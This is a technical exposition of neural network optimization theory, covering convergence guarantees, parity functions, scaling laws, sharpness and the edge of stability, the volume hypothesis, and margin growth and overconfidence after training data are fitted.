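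Proofs for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are recent and partial. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) proves near-optimality for shallow transformers without massive overparameterization. For very deep and wide ones, *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves convergence to a global minimum if, at the start of training, the loss is small enough and a matrix like $H_0$ is positive. According to *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026), researchers have only such local guarantees for deep transformers in this infinite-width setting.

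*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) drops the assumption that the weights barely move. That assumption makes a network behave almost like a linear model, which poorly describes networks that learn useful internal features. Wang's theorem covers multi-layer transformers and almost every starting point, but it guarantees only that gradient descent reaches a near-stationary point, where the gradient is small. Outside a negligible set of weights, every exact stationary point is a global minimum, but a small gradient need not mean a small loss, because the factor that connects the two can shrink during training. The theorem also requires one layer to be wider than the number of examples times the dimension of each, which is 50 million units for 50,000 examples of 1,000 numbers each.

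Theory explains why gradient descent can reach zero training loss in several idealized settings, and experiments show that it can do so in many practical ones. Neither supports a general rule that gradient descent finds any function a network can represent.

### Parities

Gradient descent can fail to reach the lowest training loss when the labels come from a parity function. Each input has $d$ bits, and one randomly chosen subset of positions, hidden from the network, determines the labels. The label is +1 if the number of ones in those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network that was large enough to represent every such function. It did worse as $d$ increased, and at about $d=30$ it did no better than guessing in any reasonable training time.

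The cause is the gradient itself. With squared loss, the gradient of the expected loss depends on the secret function only through an average of the label times a quantity $g(x)$, which is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. There are $2^d$ possible parity functions, and over random inputs they are all uncorrelated with one another. A fixed function such as $g$ cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once, because its squared correlations with all of them sum to at most the average of $g^2$. For a randomly chosen parity, then,

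$$\text{average squared signal in the gradient}\le\frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

where $G^2$ is the average squared size of the derivatives over all the weights. At $d=30$ the signal is typically no more than about $G/33{,}000$. A batch of data would need roughly a billion examples before its sampling noise fell to that level, and with that much effort one could simply try all $2^{30}$ subsets.

The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network would not help. It is a theorem about gradients and does not depend on any unproven conjecture in complexity theory. Parities are not hard to learn by other means. Solving linear equations by elimination, with arithmetic modulo 2, recovers the subset from little more than 30 examples. Gradient training has difficulty because the slope of the loss contains almost no information about where the solution is.

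The result concerns the expected loss on fresh inputs, so a large enough network could still memorize a fixed list of examples labelled by a parity, as it could memorize random labels. SGD can also overcome the barrier in some cases. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from a carefully constructed starting point that doesn't depend on the secret subset. This result is for a specially designed network and doesn't show that SGD can do the same from ordinary random starting weights.

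### Why language models stay above the minimum

Large language models do not reach zero loss, partly because text is not fully predictable. The next word is nearly certain after "the capital of France is", but many words could reasonably follow "she ordered the". Even a perfect predictor would therefore have a positive average log loss on new text, equal to the entropy of the text.

The usual summary of how the loss depends on the size of a training run is

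$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ an estimate of the irreducible part. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to over 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published in 2022. They obtained $E=1.69$ nats per token, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $a=0.34$ and $b=0.28$. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from the published charts and fitted it again in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*. Their values were $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $B=2{,}085$, $a=0.35$ and $b=0.37$.

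DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first fit puts its loss about 0.25 nats above $E$, and the second about 0.16. The two estimates of $E$ differ by 0.13 nats, so the gap between the model's loss and $E$ is quite uncertain. The constants also apply to one kind of model and one body of text, and $E$ is an extrapolation to infinite model size and data.

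The last term of the formula alone shows that such runs stop short of a global minimum of the expected loss. A model of the same size trained on more text reaches a lower loss, so there are better settings of the same weights that the shorter run did not reach.

Developers stop there because going further costs too much. A run's computation is roughly proportional to $N\times D$. Under the second fit, halving the gap to $E$ takes about seven times as many weights and seven times as much text, and therefore nearly 50 times the computation.

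Pretraining also usually goes through its data only once. Each batch is then new text, so its gradient estimates the slope of the expected loss on text in general. The model has few chances to revisit and memorize a passage, whereas Zhang and colleagues' networks trained on the same images many times.

A model like Chinchilla could not memorize its training data exactly. Its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold about 1.1 trillion bits, while its 1.4 trillion training tokens contain about 3.4 trillion bits if the text has an entropy of 1.69 nats (2.4 bits) per token. The model is therefore not overparameterized relative to its training data, and proofs that depend on fitting every example do not apply to it.

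Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) proved a negative result for ReLU networks trained with squared loss in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. When no exact fit exists, SGD, Adam and several related methods miss the global minimum with a probability that approaches 1 as the networks grow. A large network with random starting weights almost certainly contains some units that are inactive on every possible input. Their gradients are zero, so training never changes them. Different weights would let these units improve the fit on some example, so the final loss is above the minimum.

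The theorem does not establish how far above the minimum the loss ends up, and Do and colleagues stress that it may still be close to optimal. A few inactive units in a huge network may raise the loss very little. Modern language models use log loss and often smoother activation functions, so the theorem is at most an analogy for them.

### Early stopping

Developers sometimes stop training while the training loss is still falling, even when they could continue. In the usual method, early stopping, they keep the weights from the point where the loss on held-out data was lowest.

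The quadratic case shows why stopping short of the lowest training loss can help. In linear regression, the curvature along a direction is the average squared size of the inputs in that direction. Where the curvature is low, the data vary little, so the best-fitting weight mostly reflects noise in the labels. With the same label noise, the random error in that weight is about 32 times as large at curvature $h=0.001$ as at $h=1$. A run of 100 steps fits the weight in the $h=1$ direction and leaves the weight in the $h=0.001$ direction within 1% of its starting value.

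Stopping early therefore works as regularization, meaning anything that discourages a model from fitting noise. Its effect resembles that of adding a penalty $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ to the loss when the weights start at zero. With the penalty, a fraction $\lambda/(h+\lambda)$ of the error remains at the optimum. If $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps, which is 0.1 here, 9% of the error remains at $h=1$ and 99% at $h=0.001$. The match with early stopping is rough for steep directions and close for flat ones.

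A short run would barely move towards an extreme solution that lay far away along directions in which the loss hardly changes. Adam weakens this protection because it enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are small. Early stopping can also do harm when a flat direction contains real signal.

The practical benefit of early stopping varies. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on the true ImageNet labels with weight decay but no other regularization. Its accuracy on test images peaked at 72.6% and ended at 67.2%. That gap is a little optimistic as an estimate of the benefit, since they used the test images to pick the peak. On CIFAR10 they saw no potential benefit from stopping early.

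### Many networks with zero loss

Even if an overparameterized network reaches zero training loss, its weights could still take many values, and these can give very different predictions on new inputs. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its only training example has input (1, 1) and label 2. Any weights that sum to 2 give zero loss. The settings (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98) are all global minima, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 100.

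Large networks that fit the training set perfectly can also differ widely in test accuracy. Among Zhang and colleagues' networks that reached 100% training accuracy on the true CIFAR10 labels, test accuracy ranged from 51% to 89%. Much of that range comes from differences in architecture and data augmentation, but one can also produce a bad solution deliberately. A network trained on the training images with correct labels and the test images with random labels would fit the training set perfectly and fail on the test set.

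*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) treats the zero-loss solutions as a continuous set and examines which parts of it gradient descent can settle in. In the toy model, gradient descent from zero goes to (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights, because both weights always receive the same gradient. The extreme solution (100, −98) has the same loss, so the training objective doesn't favour it over (1, 1). Anyone arguing that training produces extreme behaviour has to show either that the extreme solution has a lower training loss or that the training process favours it among solutions with equal loss.

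## Whether gradient descent can reach isolated optima

In the landscape with a broad hill and a narrow spike, gradient steps missed the spike because the slope of the hill never led there, and because a step from inside the spike would have jumped out of it. In real networks, the step size does keep training away from some narrow solutions, but the small size of a region is a poor guide to whether training can reach it.

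### Sharpness and volume

A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if the loss rises slowly. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue gives the curvature only in the steepest direction. A minimum's volume is the size of the region around it where the loss stays below some threshold, such as 0.1, so it accounts for every direction.

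Along a direction with curvature $h$, the loss at distance $w$ from the minimum is about $\tfrac12hw^2$ higher than at the bottom. It stays within ε of the bottom as long as

$$|w|<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h}$$

so a quarter of the curvature gives twice the width.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that in a network with N weights, a region twice as wide in every direction has $2^N$ times the volume. For a million weights, that is a factor of about 10^301,000. Even 1% more width in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10^4,300, so if training picked a low-loss point at random, it would practically always land in the wider of two such regions.

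### Rescaling the layers

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed a serious flaw in these definitions. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying all the weights going into a hidden layer by 10 and dividing all the weights coming out of it by 10 changes the curvature but leaves the output the same for every input.

A network that predicts $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ and is trained on one example, with input 1 and label 1, has loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ when both weights are positive. Every positive pair of weights whose product is 1 is therefore a global minimum, and all these pairs give the same function because they differ only in how the weights are scaled. The sharpness at each minimum is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling the weights in this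 way can make a minimum of any one-hidden-layer ReLU network arbitrarily sharp, provided the Hessian at that minimum is not zero.

The low-loss region in the example is an infinitely long strip along the curve $w_1w_2=1$, and it has infinite area. The same paper proves that every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers has infinite volume, so plain volume cannot rank these minima.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines a measure that does not change under certain rescalings. Fan and colleagues scale their test movements to the size of each layer's weights, and count only points that can be reached in a straight line from the minimum without crossing the loss threshold. In a two-weight example like the one above, they calculate that the area of this straight-line region is the same everywhere along the curve. Scherlis and Belrose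 (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, replace volume with the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in the region, which cannot be infinite.

SGD also seems to move networks away from artificially rescaled weights quickly. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling made the sharpness jump, but it soon fell again under further SGD, and the network recovered nearly the same function. The objection of Dinh and colleagues therefore shows that sharpness is not a property of the function a network computes. Sharpness still affects where training can go, because gradient descent moves the weights and the curvature of the loss affects how they move.

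### The limit set by the step size

The error in a quadratic bowl shrinks only if the factor that multiplies it at each step, (1 − step size × $h$), lies between −1 and 1, which requires

$$h<\frac{2}{\text{step size}}$$

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit on step size with a bowl that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8, so the weight overshoots the minimum every time but lands closer to it. With a step size of 0.11, each step multiplies that error by −1.2, and after 50 steps it is about 9,000 times as large.

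Gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore cannot settle into a quadratic minimum whose sharpness exceeds the limit, no matter how low the loss is at the bottom. A step size of 0.01 rules out sharpness above 200. With a loss threshold of 0.1, the same step size rules out any minimum that extends less than about 0.03 to either side in its steepest direction. This obstacle to reaching narrow optima does not depend on how many weights the network has.

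### Sharpness in real training

Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness while training a range of networks, including a small transformer, by gradient descent on all the training data at once. The sharpness tended to rise to 2 divided by the step size and then hover at or just above that value. They call this the edge of stability. If the loss were quadratic, training would diverge once the sharpness exceeded this threshold. In the real networks, the weights started to swing back and forth along the steepest direction and the loss spiked, but it kept falling over longer periods.

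The limit on sharpness kept training at a practical step size out of much sharper regions that gradient descent would otherwise have entered. When an image classifier called VGG was trained on CIFAR-10 with nearly infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Training with a fixed step size small enough to remain stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps. At a step size of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

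A smaller step size raises the limit on sharpness. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had levelled off. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit. Developers usually lower the step size towards the end of training, which lets the network enter narrower regions than it could before.

With SGD the sharpness does not settle at any predictable value, though larger steps and smaller batches still lead to flatter regions. Adam has a looser limit. It applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling of each weight's step, and according to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) it equals

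$$\frac{2}{\text{step size}}\times\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\beta_1$ is the fraction of the running average gradient that Adam keeps from one step to the next. At the common setting of 0.9, the second factor is 19. The ordinary sharpness, without the rescaling, can go on rising even after the rescaled one has reached its limit.

Measuring the Hessian of a large language model takes too much computation, so Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, instead find the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss, and divide 2 by it. By this measure, sharpness kept rising through the training of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. In smaller language models, sharpness fell while the learning rate was warming up, stayed near the limit while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed.

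In the most recent study, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with up to 787 million weights. At many points during training, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on that. At most of these points, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate and diverged at a slightly higher one, so the models were close to the stability limit. But they were no longer close to it once the learning rate had become small enough, or when the batches were below a certain size.

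Cai and colleagues had to remove the effect of negative curvature before they could see this, and they found negative curvature in all their pretraining runs. The loss surface bends downwards in a direction of negative curvature, so a model with such directions is not at a minimum, whether sharp or flat. The usual image of training as a ball settling in one of many basins fits small image classifiers better than language models.

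### Deliberately bad minima

A sharp minimum matters here only if it makes the network behave differently. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced such minima by adding a second term to the loss that rewarded the network for getting a separate set of "poison" examples wrong. A large enough network can make both terms small at once.

They tried this on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Ordinary training gave 97.1% accuracy on test images, and poisoned training gave 28.2%. Both networks had the same architecture and starting weights, and both reached 100% on the training images.

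To compare volumes, they moved away from each minimum in 3,000 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the loss passed 0.1. The volume is proportional to the average of the Nth power of this distance. On SVHN, the good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones.

A small difference in width can produce this large a difference in volume. In a network with about 270,000 weights, the size of one that Huang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a region only 9% wider in every direction would have 10^10,000 times the volume. The volume estimate is also uncertain, because a few rare, very flat directions can contain most of the volume, and a sample of random directions will usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose warn that estimates of this kind are probably too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved the method and still found a smaller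 volume for a poisoned network than for a normal one, so the claim that the poisoned network's volume is smaller is better supported than any estimate of how much smaller.

Huang and colleagues also tested a problem whose natural solution is sharp. They arranged red and blue points in rings that a circle between them could separate. With a wide gap between the rings, the network consistently found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, any such circle had to pass extremely close to the points, and SGD instead produced irregular boundaries that picked out red points. They attribute this to the small volume of the circular solution, but the narrow gap may also have made the problem harder in other ways, such as by requiring larger weights.

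On a simpler dataset, Huang and colleagues found bad minima close to SGD's path to a good solution. They stopped SGD at many points along the path and switched to the poisoned loss. From every point, training quickly reached a nearby minimum with test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Without the switch, SGD ended at 98.5%.

Gradient descent found these minima despite their small volume, once the loss had a term that sloped towards them. Ordinary training did not reach them because its loss had no such slope.

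### Starting in a bad place

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, got SGD to a bad minimum without changing the final loss. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it memorized them all. They then trained from those weights on the original images with the correct labels.

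With plain SGD, an 18-layer ResNet reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both this bad start and an ordinary random one. But its test accuracy was 56.0% after the bad start and 84.8% after the random one. On CIFAR-100, the bad start lowered test accuracy by as much as 40 percentage points for some networks.

They then added a penalty on large weights, augmentation and momentum, all common in practice, both separately and in combination. Augmentation randomly crops and flips the training images, and momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one.

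| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Any one of them undid most of the damage, and with any two the gap was below one percentage point.

The distance the weights moved helps explain why plain SGD failed. It moved the ResNet's weights by 95% of their final size from a random start, but by only 21% from the bad start. The network had already memorized so much that a small change was enough to fit the correct labels, and the gradient vanished before the weights had moved far. Augmentation and the weight penalty change the objective, so a memorizing solution no longer has the lowest loss and the loss slopes downward away from it. Momentum doesn't change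 the objective, and Liu and colleagues leave open exactly how these three features work.

Random noise can also move SGD out of a minimum. At a minimum that fits every example exactly, the gradient is zero on every batch, so plain SGD stops. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, kept it moving by randomly flipping labels with probability 0.2 during training. They started from two networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. One came from gradient descent on the full dataset and had 76% test accuracy, and the other came from Liu and colleagues' procedure and had 48%. With label noise, the better network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the worse one came within one percentage point of it.

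A valley with a varying width shows the mechanism. Let $v$ be the position along the valley floor and $u$ the distance from the floor, with the loss equal to $\tfrac12h(v)u^2$. The floor itself has zero loss everywhere, so without noise nothing pushes the weights along it. Noise in the labels keeps knocking them off the floor, so that $u^2$ has some positive average $s^2$. The average slope along the valley is then

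$$\tfrac12\,h'(v)\,s^2$$

and gradient descent drifts towards smaller $h$, where the valley is wider. In the two-weight network above, this drift would carry the weights from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1) without changing what the network computes.

Damian and colleagues proved more generally that SGD with label noise behaves like gradient descent on the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness, and that it comes close to a point where the slope of this combined loss is nearly zero. They assume that training starts near a minimum with almost no loss. The penalty is stronger with larger steps and smaller batches, and momentum at the common setting of 0.9 makes it ten times stronger.

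All of these experiments use an artificial starting point, since nobody trains a useful model on random labels first. But language models go through several stages of training. If an earlier stage left a model with a bad solution that also satisfied the later objective, the later stage might change the model very little, unless noise or some other pressure moved it away from that solution.

### The volume hypothesis

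These results suggest a general explanation, known as the volume hypothesis, for why trained networks usually work well on new data. The hypothesis is that networks that generalize well take up far more of the space of weights than networks that merely fit the training data, and that training mostly ends up in the larger regions. If this is right, training would be unlikely to reach an extreme solution that takes up very little of the space, even if that solution fit the training data perfectly.

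Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions. In the strongest, training ends at each setting of the weights with a probability density proportional to

$$\text{starting density}\times e^{-\text{loss}}$$

This is what Bayesian inference would give if the starting distribution were the prior. Which of two equally good solutions training reached would then depend only on how common each was at the start, not on the optimizer. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Even within one basin, gradient descent reduces the error in steep directions much faster than in flat ones, so the final weights don't have the distribution that Bayesian inference would give.

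A weaker version compares separate regions A and B that both have low loss:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\text{volume of }A}{\text{volume of }B}+\log\frac{\text{average density in }A}{\text{average density in }B}$$

Here volume means a region's probability under the starting distribution, and density means how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a typical point in the region. The equation is true by definition. The weak hypothesis is that the volume term is larger than the density term, so training may favour some regions for other reasons, but not by enough to outweigh a big difference in volume.

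The most direct evidence comes from a "guess and check" procedure that Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested in 2022. It draws random weights until some give a low training loss. Scherlis and Belrose report that the resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, which suggests that much of the generalization people attribute to SGD comes from the architecture. However, random guessing works only on very easy problems, and Fan and colleagues note that the confirmations come from small versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues found evidence that SGD produces a given function roughly as often as a Bayesian sampler whose prior is the distribution of functions given by randomly initialized networks.

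Fan and colleagues trained one MNIST network on 60 images and another on all 60,000, then compared their volumes using the loss on the 60 images alone. Both networks fit those images. The network trained on 60 images had the larger volume but a test accuracy of only about 67%, compared with about 98% for the other. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

This supports the claim that gradient descent favours large volumes, since training on the 60 images never produces the better network. But it also shows that a larger volume doesn't imply better behaviour. The designers would have preferred the narrow solution, and shrinking the volume of the alternatives took more data. A bias towards large volumes therefore protects against unintended solutions only if they are narrower than the intended one, and not if they are broad and crude.

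The bias also had exceptions on modular arithmetic and on a toy problem with two interlocking spirals, where training sometimes ended in minima with a smaller volume than those found with larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these small minima that their total volume is large. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test because the minima are hard to count.

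In modular arithmetic, the volume also shrank steadily as training increased from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. The training loss hardly changed, but gradient descent moved from a large region into a small one with much higher test accuracy.

### Tiny targets that training hits

The main difficulty for any argument from volume is that every useful trained network has a tiny one. Scherlis and Belrose estimated this for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. They defined its local volume as the probability that weights drawn from the distribution used to initialize it would fall in a region around the trained weights where the predictions differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average. Their estimate was

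$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times10^{8}}}$$

This is a chance of one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization is slightly different, because it would also count every other setting of the weights that is at least as good.

The estimate is almost certainly not too large, but the true volume could be much larger, and Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close they are. This hardly affects the argument, because even if the exponent were a thousand times too big, the chance would still be 1 in 10^360,000. Random guessing would never find the model at those odds, but gradient training found it in an ordinary run.

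A bowl-shaped loss shows how this is possible. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1^2+\dots+w_N^2)$ and the target is the region where every weight is within 0.01 of zero. If each weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of hitting the target is 1 in 10^(2N). For 31 million weights, that is 1 in 10^62,000,000. But gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies every weight by 0.9 at each step, so after 44 steps all of them are inside the target. The same 44 steps are enough for any number of weights, because the gradient contains a separate slope for each weight and each step adjusts them all at once.

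The target in this example is as flat as the rest of the bowl, and every starting point leads to it. The spike beside the hill takes up 0.2% of its range, making it far larger than the bowl's target, yet gradient descent misses it because the hill has no improving path to the spike, whereas the bowl has one to its target. A small volume alone does not put a solution out of reach, though volume can still influence which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

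The parity functions are a more realistic case of a missing path, since the gradient contains almost no information about where the solution is. In reinforcement learning, a path can also be missing because the model never tries the behaviour that would earn the reward.

However, some extreme solutions in the AI risk literature, such as molecular smiley faces, do seem to have paths that gradient descent could follow. If so, it does not matter that they are a tiny fraction of all possible outcomes. An argument that training will not reach an extreme optimum has to show that the path breaks off somewhere, or that the solution is too sharp for the step sizes in use.

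Scherlis and Belrose propose a measure closer to this, the probability that training starts from weights that lead to a given final behaviour. This is almost exactly the chance that SGD produces the behaviour. It is 100% for the bowl at any number of weights, and practically zero for the spike with the step size of 0.4 used there.

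## What training does after the data are fitted

Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss slows to a halt as it nears the minimum. When a network can fit its training data, log loss has no minimum at any finite weights, so training keeps changing the weights even after the network classifies every example correctly.

Log loss, $-\log p$, is zero only if $p$, the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, is exactly 1. The network computes $p$ from a score for each possible answer, and the result is

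$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

With two possible answers, the margin $m$ is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. With more answers, the logarithm of the sum of the wrong answers' exponentiated scores replaces the single wrong score. A margin of 5 gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3% and a margin of 10 gives it 99.995%, but no finite margin gives 100%. Raising the margin therefore always lowers the loss a little, unless the same input appears in the data with different answers. The best margins are finite in that case.

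### Growth without end

Take a model with a single weight $w$, whose margin is $w$ and whose loss is $e^{-w}$. This is almost the same as log loss once $w$ is large. The slope of the loss is $-e^{-w}$, so with very small steps

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=e^{-w},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\log(1+t)$$

if $w$ starts at zero. Here $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The weight is about 6.9 at $t$ = 1,000 and 13.8 at a million, so doubling it took a thousand times as much training. Doubling it again, to 27.6, takes a million times as much again. At $t$ = 1,000,000 the loss is within a millionth of its lowest possible value, although the weight is still infinitely far from the optimum.

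With a second weight, we can see what happens to the model's decisions. The model answers "yes" when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive and "no" otherwise, and we train it on two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with the correct answer "yes". The same calculation gives $w_1=\log(1+t)$ and $w_2=\tfrac12\log(1+4t)$.

| t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂ / w₁ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
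| 10^6 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 0.55 | 10^-6 |
| 10^12 | 27.6 | 14.5 | 0.525 | 10^-12 |

Both weights grow without limit, but their ratio approaches 1/2. Only the ratio affects the decision boundary, the line where the answer switches from "yes" to "no". At the start of training the ratio is 2, and the boundary passes within 0.45 of the first example. At a ratio of 1/2 the boundary is 0.89 from both examples. Every other line through the origin passes closer to at least one of them, so this boundary is the maximum-margin separator.

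Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same thing happens whenever a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly. For any starting point and any small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\text{a remainder that grows much more slowly}$$

where $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction. The reason is that each example pulls on the weights with a strength of about $e^{-m}$. An example with a margin of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a margin of 10, so the examples closest to the boundary soon control where it goes, and it moves away from them until their pulls balance.

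Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary very slowly. For almost every dataset, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. The result is also specific to gradient descent. In one of Soudry and colleagues' tests, Adam also reached zero training error but did not converge to the maximum-margin boundary.

As training continues, the classifier's confidence becomes extreme, but its decision boundary converges to a fairly ordinary one with a wide margin. A wide margin usually helps on new data, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) cites standard theoretical bounds that support this. So even when the optimum is at infinity, the classifier's decisions need not be strange, at least if it only has to pick the most likely answer.

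### Deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks whose output grows by a factor of $c^L$ when every weight grows by a factor of $c$. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Scaling up the weights increases the margin without changing any decision, so Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin on the training data by the overall size of the weights, raised to the power $L$.

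Lyu and Li proved that a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls once the loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy. The direction of the weights approaches solutions that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. These conditions guarantee the largest possible margin in a linear model but not in a deep network, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent does not reach the largest margin. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small steps.

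A deep network can become more confident with only a small increase in its weights. Their size grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, where $t$ is training time and $L$ is the number of layers. In a network with ten layers, increasing the weights by 7% doubles the margin.

Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST at a constant step size. The normalized margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, but it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below 10^-800. Few developers would train to a loss that low, so ordinary runs barely begin to approach the limit the theorem describes.

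### Overconfidence on new data

Growing confidence lowers the loss on examples the network gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. For example, if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 nats. If all the scores double, the network still ranks the wrong answer first, and the loss rises to about 9.2 nats.

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes and recorded its performance on held-out validation images:

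| Passes | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. If nearly all of the final validation loss came from the misclassified images, their average loss was about 13 nats, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 600,000 for the correct answer. Early stopping based on validation loss would have kept the weights from the 50th pass and missed a gain of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. But most of that gain came before the network had fully fitted the data, and the last 3,600 passes reduced the error by only 0.2 points.

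*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in language models. It found that models are better calibrated early in training, and that later training or fine-tuning adds little accuracy but substantially more calibration error. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right about 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90%. The experiments covered image classification and multiple-choice questions.

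*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that margin growth explains extreme confidence but not miscalibration, which appears only when confidence rises faster than accuracy. A network that is always right should be nearly certain. But training raises confidence according to results on the training data, where a fitted network makes no mistakes, so the network can be overconfident on new data. For example, *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) found that the Muon optimizer produced unusually large training margins and almost no calibration error on the training data, but severe overconfidence on test data. It also found that calibration error rose and later fell together with sharpness during training, so longer training does not always make calibration worse.

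### Where rounding stops the drift

With exact arithmetic the margin would grow forever, but computers store only a limited number of digits. The usual formula for $p$ adds $e^{-m}$ to 1. When $e^{-m}$ is too small, the sum rounds to exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient on the correct answer's score are both zero.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated the margin at which this happens for three common number formats:

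| Format | Cut-off margin | Probability left for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5.5 | about 1 in 250 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | about 1 in 16 million |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | about 1 in 9 × 10^15 |

The one-weight model would reach the first cut-off at $t$ = 244 and the second at $t$ = 16 million.

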